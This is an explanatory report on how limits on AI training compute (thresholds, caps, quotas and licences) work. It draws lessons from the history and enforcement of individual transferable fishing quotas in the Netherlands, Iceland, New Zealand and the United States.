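# Compute caps and thresholds: how limits on AI computing power work and what institutions they need

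## What compute thresholds, caps, quotas and licences are

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) computing power are rules that depend on how much computation a developer uses to build an AI model, or on how many specialised chips it holds. People in the field call computing power "compute". Governments already use some of these limits. The European Union places extra duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and the United States requires permission to export advanced AI chips to China. Some researchers propose going further and banning the largest training projects.

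A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust repeatedly while processing data, which is called training. Developers found that performance on the training task improves predictably with more computation, so they used more. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, report that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Regulators can therefore reach roughly the developers of the most capable models by regulating the biggest users of compute.

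### The units

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating point is the format computers usually use to store numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 2.5 by 3.1 takes one FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

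FLOP/s looks similar to FLOP but is a rate, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The article also notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Two developers could therefore honestly report different figures for identical models. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out trial runs and later refinement. The EU's count is cumulative and includes refinement and the generation of artificial training data.

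Chips also need a common measure because their speeds differ. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI converts a mixed collection of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the peak speed of each type by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips of that type. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from them.

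Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, for numbers in an 8-bit format. At that speed, one H100 would need about 160 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need about six days. Actual runs take longer because developers cannot keep every chip at its peak.

### Four instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but may still train such models and larger ones.

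A compute cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed. It can apply to a training run, a company, a country or the world. Caps on training have so far only been proposed, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list one at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the figure at which the EU's extra duties begin, so a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below the EU threshold but exceed the cap. The literature uses these terms loosely. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, call both kinds of rule "thresholds", which are "strict" if they prohibit and "regulated" if they bring licensing or monitoring.

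A quota is the part of a total limit that one holder may use. If a country capped its AI training at 10²⁷ FLOP a year, a company with a fifth of the total would hold a quota of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No regulator yet divides training compute this way, though *LLM Harms* (2025) mentions that people have suggested cap-and-trade for FLOP, meaning a cap with tradable quotas. Quotas are already used in fishing, where Iceland gives each vessel a share of the year's permitted catch.

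A licence is official permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and officials usually grant it case by case. In January 2026, the US Department of Commerce's export-control office began weighing each application to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, where it had previously presumed it would refuse (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A licence need not contain any number, but for this one the exporter must certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States.

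Legislators can combine these instruments by using a compute threshold to determine which developers need a licence. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, described in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, would require developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training.

### Stocks and flows

A limit can apply to a stock of computing power, such as the chips in a company's data centres at a given moment, or to a flow, such as the FLOP a company uses in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million).

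The largest flow a stock of chips can produce is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by time. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, running at peak for a year, could perform about 10²⁹ FLOP, enough for about ten thousand training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit on chips therefore restricts computation only very loosely, and it leaves open whether the owner trains one enormous model or answers customers' questions. A limit on the flow is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it requires a meter or a truthful log, because inspectors can count the chips in a room but cannot see how many FLOP they performed last month.

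A limit's effect also depends on its wording. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a limit on chips owned would hardly affect two of the largest developers unless it also counted rented chips. A limit on a single training run, like the proposed 10²⁴ FLOP, is counted in FLOP but has no time period, so on its own it would let a developer make any number of runs just below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a limit can also be written in FLOP/s. This amounts to a limit on the stock of hardware, because FLOP/s measures the hardware's speed.

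### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) on four properties, and rate compute high on all four and the others high on none.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, which together draw as much electricity as a town. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

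Computing power is excludable, which means that whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also rival, since two users cannot have the same processing time. But once somebody publishes an algorithm, anybody can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

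Compute is quantifiable because chips have measurable speeds and anyone with access can count them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking them.

Finally, very few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. This concentration gives governments a small number of points at which to count or stop new chips. Sastry and colleagues warned that it could change, but Koopmanschap and Barten found it still in place in July 2026.

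*The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds two practical reasons to regulate by compute. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, so a regulator can act before the model exists, and the cost of large runs keeps universities and small firms below the threshold. The source of the case for compute warrants some caution, because several of the Sastry paper's authors worked at OpenAI. Heim and colleagues call suspicion on that account healthy in their summary.

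### An input, and only an input

Compute tracks the harms that worry legislators only loosely, because harms such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon depend on what a model can do and how people use it. Any plausible compute limit would have missed AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people do. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the more alarming example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that such a limit would also have missed. When researchers used it to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

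Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms improve performance as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-FLOP model with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Refinement after training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes as much as an increase of more than twentyfold. Developers can also improve performance by using more compute for inference, when the model is answering, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime attaches duties to training compute and none to inference.

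Heim and colleagues argue that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the few developers with the most compute will build the most capable ones, even if less capable models get cheaper to train. This argument applies to risks that depend on a model being among the most capable, but not to a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level and gets cheaper to reach every year.

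The weakness matters more for a cap than for a threshold. A developer whose harmless model exceeds a threshold does some unnecessary testing, whereas nobody is allowed to build a harmless model that exceeds a cap. The law-journal article therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer review. A cap includes no such review unless its drafters add exceptions.

### How a transferable quota works

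Fishing regulators can limit something closer to the harm. Iceland relies mainly on what Iceland Responsible Fisheries' *Management approach and supplementary measures* calls output control, a limit on the catch itself, and every tonne that a boat lands is a tonne gone from the sea. The regulator sets a total allowable catch (TAC), the amount of a fish stock that boats may take in a period. Each vessel holds a percentage of that total, and the Directorate of Fisheries' *Permits to fish* explains that owners can buy and sell these shares. Such a share is an individual transferable quota (ITQ). The vessel's limit for the year follows from one multiplication:

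vessel's catch limit = TAC × quota share

With a total allowable catch (TAC) of 10,000 tonnes, a 2% share allows its holder to catch 200 tonnes. If the regulator lowers the TAC to 8,000 tonnes, the same share allows 160. Every holder's allowance falls by a fifth, and the regulator does not have to bargain with each of them. Iceland based the first shares mainly on vessels' past catches. Economists call this grandfathering when the shares are free.

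Holders can then trade their quota. Suppose one boat makes €100 a tonne after fuel and wages, and another, with better gear, makes €300. The second can offer to lease the first's quota for €200 a tonne. The first boat then earns more by leasing than by fishing, the second still makes €100 on every extra tonne, and the total catch doesn't change. Such trades continue until nobody will pay more for a tonne of quota than its holder can make from it. Quota ends up with whoever can pay most for it, and the regulator doesn't need to know which boats are efficient. In a market for compute, however, the highest bidder might well be running the riskiest project.

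The arrangement depends on somebody counting the catch. If the first boat leases out its 200 tonnes and keeps fishing unobserved, 400 tonnes are caught against a quota of 200. The second boat's owner will soon see that he could have fished without quota and saved his money, and the price of quota will fall towards zero. Iceland's Directorate therefore keeps a running balance for each species. Megafishnet's *Icelandic catch progress as per 11 March 2021* (2021), a trade site's copy of the register, lists 213,704 tonnes of cod allowed for the season, 121,344 caught and 92,360 left, with further columns for transfers and overfishing.

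### The administrator's five jobs

Anyone who administers a limit on quantity, of cod or of compute, has five jobs:

1. Choose the unit. For fish it is usually tonnes of a species. For compute it could be FLOP per training run, FLOP per year or H100-equivalents.
2. Set the total. Someone has to decide how much is too much, and defend the figure against people who would profit from a higher one.
3. Share it out, by past use, by auction or by some other rule. A threshold spares its administrator this job, since anyone may cross it, while a licensing office does it one application at a time.
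4. Count use, and match each count to a holder.
5. Punish and revise. Breaking the limit has to cost more than it brings in, and the number has to move as conditions change. Article 51 of the EU's Act already gives the European Commission the task of amending the 10²⁵ figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

The rest of the report follows these jobs, starting with fisheries, where administrators have had decades of practice at all five.

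## How individual transferable quotas in fisheries developed

For most of history, anyone with a boat could fish in most of the sea, an arrangement economists call open access. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon explained why open access leaves fishermen poor even on rich fishing grounds. Newcomers join a fishery as long as it pays. Each takes some fish that the others would have caught but considers only his own earnings, so boats keep arriving until the average boat only covers its costs.

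Suppose a boat costs €100,000 a year to run, including a wage for its owner, and its annual catch is worth €200,000 minus €1,000 for every boat in the fleet. With 50 boats, each catch is worth €150,000 and the fleet makes a profit of €2.5 million. A 51st owner would land €149,000 of fish and make a profit of €49,000, so he joins. But he also reduces the other 50 owners' profits by €1,000 each, or €50,000 in all, so the fleet's total profit falls by €1,000. Owners keep joining until there are 100 boats, each landing €100,000 of fish and making no profit beyond the owner's wage.

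Something like this happened in Iceland. Runolfsson and Arnason report in *Initial Allocation of ITQs in the Icelandic Fisheries* that the value of Iceland's fishing capital grew by more than 1,400% between 1945 and 1983, while the real value of the catch grew by only 300%. By 1983, a given amount of capital produced less than a third of the catch value it had in 1945.

A limit on the total catch can protect the fish stock without solving Gordon's problem. If the regulator closes the fishery once the fleet has caught the total allowable catch, each owner tries to catch his fish before the others do. Owners buy bigger engines, and the season gets shorter. In 1973 the economist Francis Christy proposed giving each fisherman his own quota, in a paper subtitled "A Tentative Suggestion for Domestic Management". A fisherman with a guaranteed 200 tonnes can catch them when the weather is good and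 the price is high. David Moloney and Peter Pearse made a fuller economic case, for quotas that holders could trade, in *Quantitative Rights as an Instrument for Regulating Commercial Fisheries* (1979).

Scott, in *Introducing Property in Fishery Management*, treats individual transferable quotas as a development of the old fishing licence, which was already a weak property right. Iceland and the Netherlands adopted individual quotas without waiting for the theory, because they had too many boats for the fish they were allowed to catch. By 1979, both had been using them for several years.

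### Keeping other fleets out

A state cannot usefully divide a stock among its own boats while foreign boats take as much as they like, because they may catch whatever its own fishermen leave. Until 1976, foreign fleets took almost half the catch of demersal fish (species such as cod that live near the seabed) in Icelandic waters. In New Zealand's waters, vessels mainly from Japan, Korea and the Soviet Union were taking 90% of the known demersal finfish catch by 1977, according to Connor's *Initial Allocation of Individual Transferable Quota in New Zealand Fisheries*.

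Both countries solved this by extending their fishing limits to 200 nautical miles. Iceland did so in stages, to 4, 12, 50 and then 200 miles, according to an OECD country note. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016) dates the last stage to 1975, when Iceland claimed the zone, while Runolfsson and Arnason date it to 1976, when other countries recognised it in practice. Between the two dates, Icelandic patrol boats and British warships collided repeatedly. New Zealand extended its limit in the late 1970s. Its government then set catch limits for the deeper-water species, offered the catch to domestic companies first, and licensed foreign fleets to take what remained.

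The Netherlands could not rely on a 200-mile line, as countries elsewhere did, because it shares the North Sea with its neighbours, so it relied on an agreement instead. In 1975 the countries in the North East Atlantic fisheries organisation, NEAFC, set total catches and divided them into national quotas. The European Economic Community took over responsibility for its members' fisheries policy the following year. The neighbours had agreed to limit their catches, but the Dutch government now had to make its own fishermen keep to the Dutch share.

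### The Netherlands: good records and few inspectors

Smit writes in *Dutch Demersal North Sea Fisheries* that nobody in the Netherlands had thought hard about a management system before the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission announced in 1974 that quotas were coming. After a provisional scheme in 1975, the Dutch government gave individual vessels quotas for sole and plaice, two valuable flatfish, from 1 April 1976.

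The Netherlands could move this quickly because it already had computerized records of who had caught what. Every fishing firm had to belong to the Dutch Fish Board, a public industry body that had long required North Sea fishermen to sell through public auctions. By law, each auction sent a copy of every sale slip to the statistics authority, and officials in each port checked that it did. The Board's rule had lapsed after 1970 because it conflicted with European market law, but nearly everyone kept selling at auction out of habit.

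Officials had considered limiting engine power or days at sea but gave up the idea, partly because they did not know how well either predicted the catch. Later research found that bigger vessels caught less per unit of horsepower, so total horsepower was a poor guide to how much a fleet could catch.

The government divided the national quota among vessels in proportion to each vessel's best year for each species out of 1972, 1973 and 1974. The first quotas, which covered nine months, were severe cuts, to 42% of a vessel's best recent annual landings for sole and 54% for plaice.

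Then the owners who had changed boats began to complain. Engine power in the fleet had more than doubled between 1965 and 1975, and one new vessel often set off a chain of second-hand sales through two to four firms. A large new boat might have no landings record, or only the record of the smaller boat it had replaced. The national agricultural economics institute therefore calculated theoretical records from engine power, which annoyed owners who had caught more than average for the size of their boats. In 1977 the government compromised by basing the records of replaced vessels half on real landings and half on theoretical ones. It was still using this formula some 25 years later.

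Some companies went to court over whether the government could impose quotas at all. A Dutch court referred one case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1976 that the European Community had the power to restrict catches. This ruling gave the Dutch system a legal basis, but parliament also had to amend the national fisheries law. The Dutch Fish Board was meant to run the scheme, but it had too few staff and its members had too many competing interests, so it soon handed the job back to the ministry.

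At first the Dutch government forbade fishermen to sell or lease their quotas, partly because it feared that a few firms would accumulate them. Owners got around the ban by selling the boat with its quota, or by merging and splitting firms. Officials gradually accepted this, and permitted transfers in 1985. Davidse writes in *The Effects of Transferable Property Rights on the Fleet Capacity and Ownership* that until the mid-1980s the quotas were little more than "a piece of paper", because the government hardly enforced them. The government built up the legal framework between 1987 and 1989 and introduced strict landing controls in 1988. In 1993 groups of fishermen began to pool and manage their members' quotas, and about 95% of the fleet joined. Good sales records had let the Dutch allocate quotas in about a year, but it took more than another decade to put in place the inspectors and legal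 procedures to enforce them.

### Iceland: one fishery at a time

Iceland put a total limit on its herring catch in 1969. The stock kept shrinking, and in 1972 the government closed the fishery. When it partly reopened in 1975, there was too little herring for the whole fleet, so the ministry licensed only vessels that had caught herring in the late 1960s and were still operating. The main group, which fished with purse seines (large encircling nets), received equal individual quotas, but at first each eligible vessel got a quota only every other year.

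These quotas were so small that owners wanted to combine them. Like the Dutch, they found ways to transfer quotas against the rules, and in 1979 the ministry agreed to the industry's request for fairly free transfers. The capelin fishery came next. Owners of the larger boats met in June 1980 and asked the ministry to restrict entry and give each licensed vessel a quota. The ministry licensed 52 vessels, down from the 68 that had fished the year before, and divided two-thirds of the quota equally and one-third by hold size.

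Cod was harder to manage because far more people depended on it. Iceland set overall limits for cod and the other main demersal species in 1976 but struggled to uphold them. In 1977 it tried restricting the number of days each vessel could fish. New vessels could still join, so the ministry had to keep cutting the days. Deep-sea trawlers could fish for cod on 323 days in 1977 but only 215 in 1981. Meanwhile, owners kept paying for boats that spent more and more of the year tied up.

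After Iceland's cod stock fell sharply, the fishing industry's own associations proposed trying vessel quotas for one year. Parliament agreed on 22 December 1983, with the bill passing the upper chamber by 11 of 20 votes. A committee of officials, vessel owners and fishermen worked out the details in January, and the ministry issued the regulations in February 1984. Iceland could set up the system within weeks because it already had a fisheries ministry, a marine research institute with its own survey ships, records of each vessel's catch, and associations that could speak for most of the industry. It had to add an allocation formula and a three-member appeals committee.

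The formula gave each vessel its average share of the total catch over the previous three years. The committee raised the shares of vessels that had been under repair or had joined the fleet late, and other owners also complained and won changes. From 1985, to keep enough political support, Parliament also let owners choose a limit on fishing days instead of a quota. Owners who chose this option could use large catches to claim a larger quota share later, so the concession partly brought back the race for fish that quotas were meant to end.

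Accounts differ on whether Iceland's 1984 system was an ITQ system. ICSF's *Iceland*, from an organisation that supports fishworkers, notes that between 1984 and 1990 owners could not divide a quota or permanently remove it from its vessel, except in cases such as shipwreck or sale abroad. *Allocation of Demersal Harvest Rights in Iceland* also disputes the common belief, relied on in several court judgments, that the country had a full ITQ system from 1984. For cod and other demersal fish, 1990 is the safer date for full transferability. That year's Fisheries Management Act abolished the fishing-days option, made the system permanent and brought nearly all fisheries under one set of rules, though vessels under six tons stayed outside the system.

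The Act did not settle what a quota holder owned. Under its first article, the fish stocks are the common property of the nation and quotas do not give their holders irrevocable rights. Tax officials could not agree whether bought quota was an asset or a running cost, and left the question to the courts. Banks were unsure whether they could take quota as security for a loan. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a rule limiting fishing licences to vessels already fishing in 1990 and their replacements, because the rule treated citizens unequally. Parliament opened licences to all registered vessels in January 1999, but anyone fishing for a species with a catch limit still needed quota. By then Parliament had amended the Act in seven of its first nine years.

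Most vessel owners were happy with the allocation because they had received for free a right that later became very valuable. During the 1990s much of the public came to see this as unfair, as did people in villages whose quota had been sold elsewhere. Runolfsson and Arnason caution that this is their impression, because nobody had reliably studied these opinions. They think no other allocation was feasible while the fleet was facing deep cuts. With hindsight, they would have told people more clearly how much money was at stake and defined the right so that later governments could address fairness.

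### New Zealand: the whole system at once

The New Zealand government was partly responsible for the country's fleet problem. In 1963 it dropped its restrictive licensing and began to subsidise fishing so that local boats could compete with foreign ones. The domestic fleet grew from 2,161 vessels in 1967 to 5,178 in 1977. Catches of snapper, the most valuable inshore fish, then fell sharply, and in 1982 the government stopped issuing new permits. A new Fisheries Act in 1983 removed 1,500 to 1,800 part-time fishermen by redefining who counted as a commercial fisherman. This made almost no difference to landings, but it left the government with fewer people to deal with when it allocated quotas.

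The deep-water fishery served as a trial. In 1983 the government divided most of the domestic catch limit for seven species or groups of species among the seven largest companies and two consortia of smaller ones, taking account of each company's catch and its investment in boats, factories and jobs. Each of the nine holders received at least 2,000 tonnes. Ministry staff learned to set limits and record changes of ownership, and the companies, which also fished inshore, became firm supporters of quotas.

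The government consulted widely before acting on the inshore fisheries. About 1,500 people came to twelve port meetings in September 1983, and officials held about 65 more meetings in early 1985. The fishermen's federation polled every licensed fisherman. The Cabinet approved the plan in May 1985, and the Quota Management System took effect on 1 October 1986. It covered 26 species or species groups, divided by area into 153 stocks. Holders could sell or lease their quota from the start.

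Officials based each fisherman's quota on their average catch in the best two years out of 1982, 1983 and 1984. Fishermen had been required to report their landings for years, and the data were in reasonable order, except that many had under-reported their catch to save tax. They now had to explain this to the ministry to get more quota. About 1,500 of the 2,400 people who received an assessment objected, and the reviews delayed the system by a year. *A new system*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, adds that fishermen fished more once they knew that quotas were coming and would depend on past catches.

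The recorded catches added up to far more than the inshore stocks could sustain. The ministry told each fisherman the most quota he could receive for each stock and the minimum he was guaranteed. If the new catch limit was 60% of all claims combined, a fisherman with a claim of 10 tonnes was guaranteed 6. The government then offered to buy the difference. It invited fishermen to name a price, but at those prices NZ$100 million would have bought only 60% of the cuts it needed. It then set lower prices, which achieved about a quarter of the cuts. Its final offer was about 20% lower again and came with a warning that anyone who refused would face cuts without payment, and this worked better. In total, the government paid NZ$42.5 million, an average of about NZ$2,700 a tonne, for 15,800 of the 21,500 tonnes it wanted to buy back, and cut the remaining 5,700 tonnes without payment.

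Much of the reduction did not last. A new tribunal, the Quota Appeal Authority, opened in 1987 and received about 1,100 appeals. The law required allocations to reflect a fisherman's commitment when the minister declared the fishery to be under quota in 1986, but the ministry had used catches up to 1984, so anyone who had expanded in between had a good case. For the stocks in the buy-back, the tribunal awarded more than 13,000 tonnes of extra quota, not much less than the government had paid to remove. It was still hearing some of the original cases in the mid-1990s.

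The first quotas were also fixed in tonnes. To lower a catch limit by 2,000 tonnes, the government had to buy back 2,000 tonnes of quota, which would have cost about NZ$5.4 million at the average buy-back price. It had chosen this design because it expected deep-water catches to grow and hoped to sell new quota at a profit. It took in about NZ$84 million from these sales, but after the initial round it never bought back quota to lower a limit. When scientists found that catches of orange roughy, a valuable deep-water fish, needed very large cuts, buying back the quota would have cost too much, and in 1990 Parliament turned the quotas into percentages of the catch limit. This moved the risk of a bad stock estimate from the taxpayer to the quota holder.

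The government's bigger mistake was to assume that the fish belonged to the state and could be given away. In the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, the Crown had promised to protect Māori fisheries. Yet officials planned the quota system without effectively consulting Māori, whose fishing they regarded as traditional and cultural rather than commercial. The national meeting on Māori fisheries took place in October 1985, after the Cabinet had made its decision, and did not directly discuss the quotas.

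Māori groups went to court, and in late 1987 the High Court granted two injunctions that stopped the government from extending the system. The government had already handed out most of the quota. Lock and Leslie (2007), in *New Zealand's Quota Management System*, trace the settlement through two laws, an interim one in 1989 and a final one in 1992. The 1992 agreement included a fifth of the quota for species added to the system later and NZ$150 million towards buying half of Sealord, a large fishing company. Connor notes that the settlement cost far more than the roughly NZ$40 million the government had made from selling deep-water quota after paying for the buy-back. He also counts the settlement as a benefit of the system, because quotas gave Māori a clear legal right to claim a share of, which helped correct an older injustice.

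### How long the pioneers took

The table gives the dates of the main legal steps. The last column adds up the years from the first catch limit to the first individual quota, from that quota to official transferability, and from transferability to the last repair listed.

| Fishery | First catch limit | First individual quota | Full official transferability | Major repairs | Years between steps |
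|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, sole and plaice | 1975 | 1976 | 1985 | 1987–89, legal framework; 1993, group management | 1 + 9 + 8 = 18 |
| Iceland, herring | 1969 | 1975 | 1979 | 1990, uniform law | 6 + 4 + 11 = 21 |
| Iceland, cod and other demersal fish | 1976 | 1984 | 1990 | 1999, licences opened | 8 + 6 + 9 = 23 |
| New Zealand, deep-water fish | about 1978 | 1983 | 1986 | 1990, percentage shares; 1992, Māori settlement | 5 + 3 + 6 = 14 |
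| New Zealand, inshore fish | 1986 | 1986 | 1986 | 1990, percentage shares; 1992, Māori settlement | 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 |

Sources disagree on a few of the dates. *The Icelandic Individual Transferable Quota System* puts the first herring quotas in 1976, a year later than Runolfsson and Arnason do. Smit dates the Dutch management groups to 1992, but Davidse gives 1993, as does *Social and economic consequences of 40 years of Dutch quota management* (Hoefnagel and de Vos, 2017). These differences change the totals by at most a year.

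New Zealand's process for inshore fish took longer than six years if we include the three years of consultation before 1986 and the appeals that continued afterwards. The government was able to move quickly partly because it could draw on the deep-water trial and on landing records from as far back as the 1970s, and had already closed the fishery to newcomers. It clearly also saved time by introducing on a single day the limit, the individual quotas and the right to trade them, but this meant that officials found the mistakes only after they had given away most of the quota.

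### The United States: quotas, a ban and new rules

The first American ITQ programme under federal fisheries law covered surf clams and ocean quahogs, two kinds of clam off the Atlantic coast. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) describes how regulators closed the fishery to new vessels in 1977 as a temporary measure and spent twelve years discussing a replacement. The regional fishery council adopted ITQs in 1989, and the Secretary of Commerce approved them in 1990. Vessels already had to record their catches in official logbooks, so the council could base each vessel's share of the quota on its past catch. For surf clams in the main fishing region, it also gave vessel capacity a 20% weight. Industry groups challenged parts of the plan in several lawsuits and lost.

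The fishery for wreckfish, a deep-water species off the south-eastern states, took far less time to adopt ITQs. It began in 1987 with two boats and had ITQs by 1992. It had fewer than 50 participants, and no town depended on it.

The much larger halibut and sablefish fisheries off Alaska adopted individual quotas in 1995. Regulators had cut the halibut season from about four months to two or three days, because the fleet could catch the whole limit in that time. Under quotas the season grew to nearly eight months.

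By 1996 many people objected to giving away valuable rights to a public resource, and that year Congress barred new individual-quota programmes. It later extended the ban until 2002. When Congress revised the fisheries law in 2007, it defined new quotas as permits that last up to ten years. The government renews these permits unless it has revoked or changed them, and it may revoke them without compensation. Trawlers on the Pacific coast began fishing under tradable quotas in January 2011.

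## What fishing quotas need in order to work, and where they failed

To enforce its quotas, New Zealand must track catches from 642 fish stocks. It relies mainly on fishermen's own reports, which it checks against records from buyers, observers and cameras.

### From the net to the register

A trawler skipper who catches a tonne of snapper off the west coast of New Zealand's North Island has to record the catch in an electronic logbook and report it daily, while a tracking device sends in the boat's position. The whole commercial fleet had both systems by the end of 2019, according to *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels*, a briefing for the fisheries minister (Bolger, 2024).

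In port, the skipper sells to a licensed fish buyer, who must send the government a separate report of the amount received. A skipper who lands 1,000 kilograms and wants to report 800 therefore needs a buyer who will also report 800. In Iceland, port staff weigh the catch on official scales and send the result to the Directorate of Fisheries, rather than leaving the weight to the skipper and buyer.

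The weight then has to be matched with a quota. At the start of each fishing year, New Zealand gives every quota owner an annual catch entitlement (ACE), an allowance in kilograms that the owner can use or sell without selling the quota itself. FishServe, a company that does this work for the government, sends each fisherman a monthly comparison of his reported catch with his ACE, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Current Deemed value rates*. The catch figure comes from the fisherman's own monthly return, as New Zealand Legislation's *Fisheries (Deemed Value and Notification of Balances) Regulations 2001* (2001) specifies, so the comparison omits any fish he doesn't report.

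### Paying for excess catch

Trawler crews cannot fully control which species they catch. In the west coast fishery, only about 15% of the snapper caught over ten years came from fishing that crews recorded as targeting snapper. If the law simply banned landing snapper without ACE, crews would have a strong reason to throw it back dead, and nobody would count it.

New Zealand charges fishermen a fee, called a deemed value, for each kilogram they catch above their annual catch entitlement (ACE). The government bills them monthly at an interim rate, usually 90% of the annual rate, and cancels the bill if they later buy enough ACE to cover the excess. Fishermen who owe more than NZ$1,000 lose their permits until they pay.

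For most stocks the deemed value rate rises with the size of the excess catch. New Zealand Legislation's *Fisheries (Total Allowable Catch, Total Allowable Commercial Catch, and Deemed Value Rates)* (2015) gives the example of a fisherman who has 100 kg of annual catch entitlement and catches 150 kg of a stock with a basic rate of NZ$1 a kilogram. He pays the basic rate for the first 20 kg of excess, NZ$1.20 a kilogram for the next 20 kg and NZ$1.40 a kilogram for the last 10 kg, or NZ$58 in total.

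The deemed value rate is hard to get right. Fisheries New Zealand's *Review of deemed value rates for selected stocks for 2023/24* (2023) proposed two higher rates for west coast snapper, which sold in port for NZ$5.34 a kilogram. The table shows what a fisherman would have left from a kilogram that his ACE did not cover, using the agency's prices from slightly different years. It leaves out fuel and wages because he has already incurred those costs once the fish is on deck.

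| What he does with the fish | Cost per kg (NZ$) | Left per kg (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|
| Buys ACE and sells the fish | 3.41 | 1.93 |
| Sells it and pays the existing deemed value | 4.48 | 0.86 |
| Sells it and pays the lower proposed rate | 5.20 | 0.14 |
| Sells it and pays the higher proposed rate | 6.00 | −0.66 |
| Throws it back | 0 | 0 |
| Sells it secretly at the full price | 0 | 5.34 |

At the existing rate, a fisherman who couldn't find any ACE still made money by landing the fish. In 2021/22, the first year of that rate, the fleet caught about 80 tonnes (roughly 5%) more snapper than its ACE allowed. At the higher proposed rate, he would lose 66 cents on each kilogram he landed, a loss he could avoid by throwing the fish overboard. Fisheries New Zealand acknowledged that the higher rate carried more risk of false reporting, but considered the risk fairly low because so many boats in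 the area had cameras.

The New Zealand Sport Fishing Council, which represents recreational fishermen, objects that deemed values encourage either overfishing or dumping, depending on the price of the fish. The table supports this objection when ACE is scarce. The rate must fall in a narrow range just below the port price to give fishermen a reason to land the fish but almost no reason to seek it out, and the port price changes. Iceland avoids this problem by basing the charge on the sale. A boat may land up to 5% of its demersal catch outside its quota and keep a fifth of what that fish sells for, while the rest goes to a public fund.

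### When cheating pays

Selling fish secretly is the most profitable choice in the table, so the authorities have to make it a bad bet. Ignoring fear of prison and plain honesty, a fisherman will obey the limit if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If he sells 10 tonnes of snapper off the books, he saves the NZ$34,100 he would have spent on ACE. In 2021/22, observers were on board for 6% of the fishing events (single hauls or sets of the net) that caught west coast snapper. If his chance of getting caught were also 6%, the penalty would have to exceed about NZ$570,000. If the chance were 30%, about NZ$114,000 would be enough.

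Actual fines can be far lower. RNZ's *Fisheries Minister Shane Jones overrode official advice for fines* (2026) mentions a court fine of NZ$3,000 for a fisherman who trawled illegally, and one of nearly NZ$70,000 for a company that failed to weigh and report coral. Even the larger fine would deter the fisherman in our example only if his chance of getting it were at least 49%.

This makes enforcement look weaker than it is. He would probably hide his 10 tonnes over several trips, and he could be caught on any of them. If he made ten trips, with a 6% chance of being caught on each, the authorities would have a 46% chance of catching him at least once. If they could then prove and punish all ten offences, a penalty of about NZ$74,000 would deter him. New Zealand courts can also order an offender to forfeit his boat, which may be worth much more than the fine. But an observer at sea does not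 see a cash sale on the quay, so 6% per trip may be too high.

A regulator who cannot raise the penalty therefore has to watch more of the fishing, which until recently meant putting an observer on the boat.

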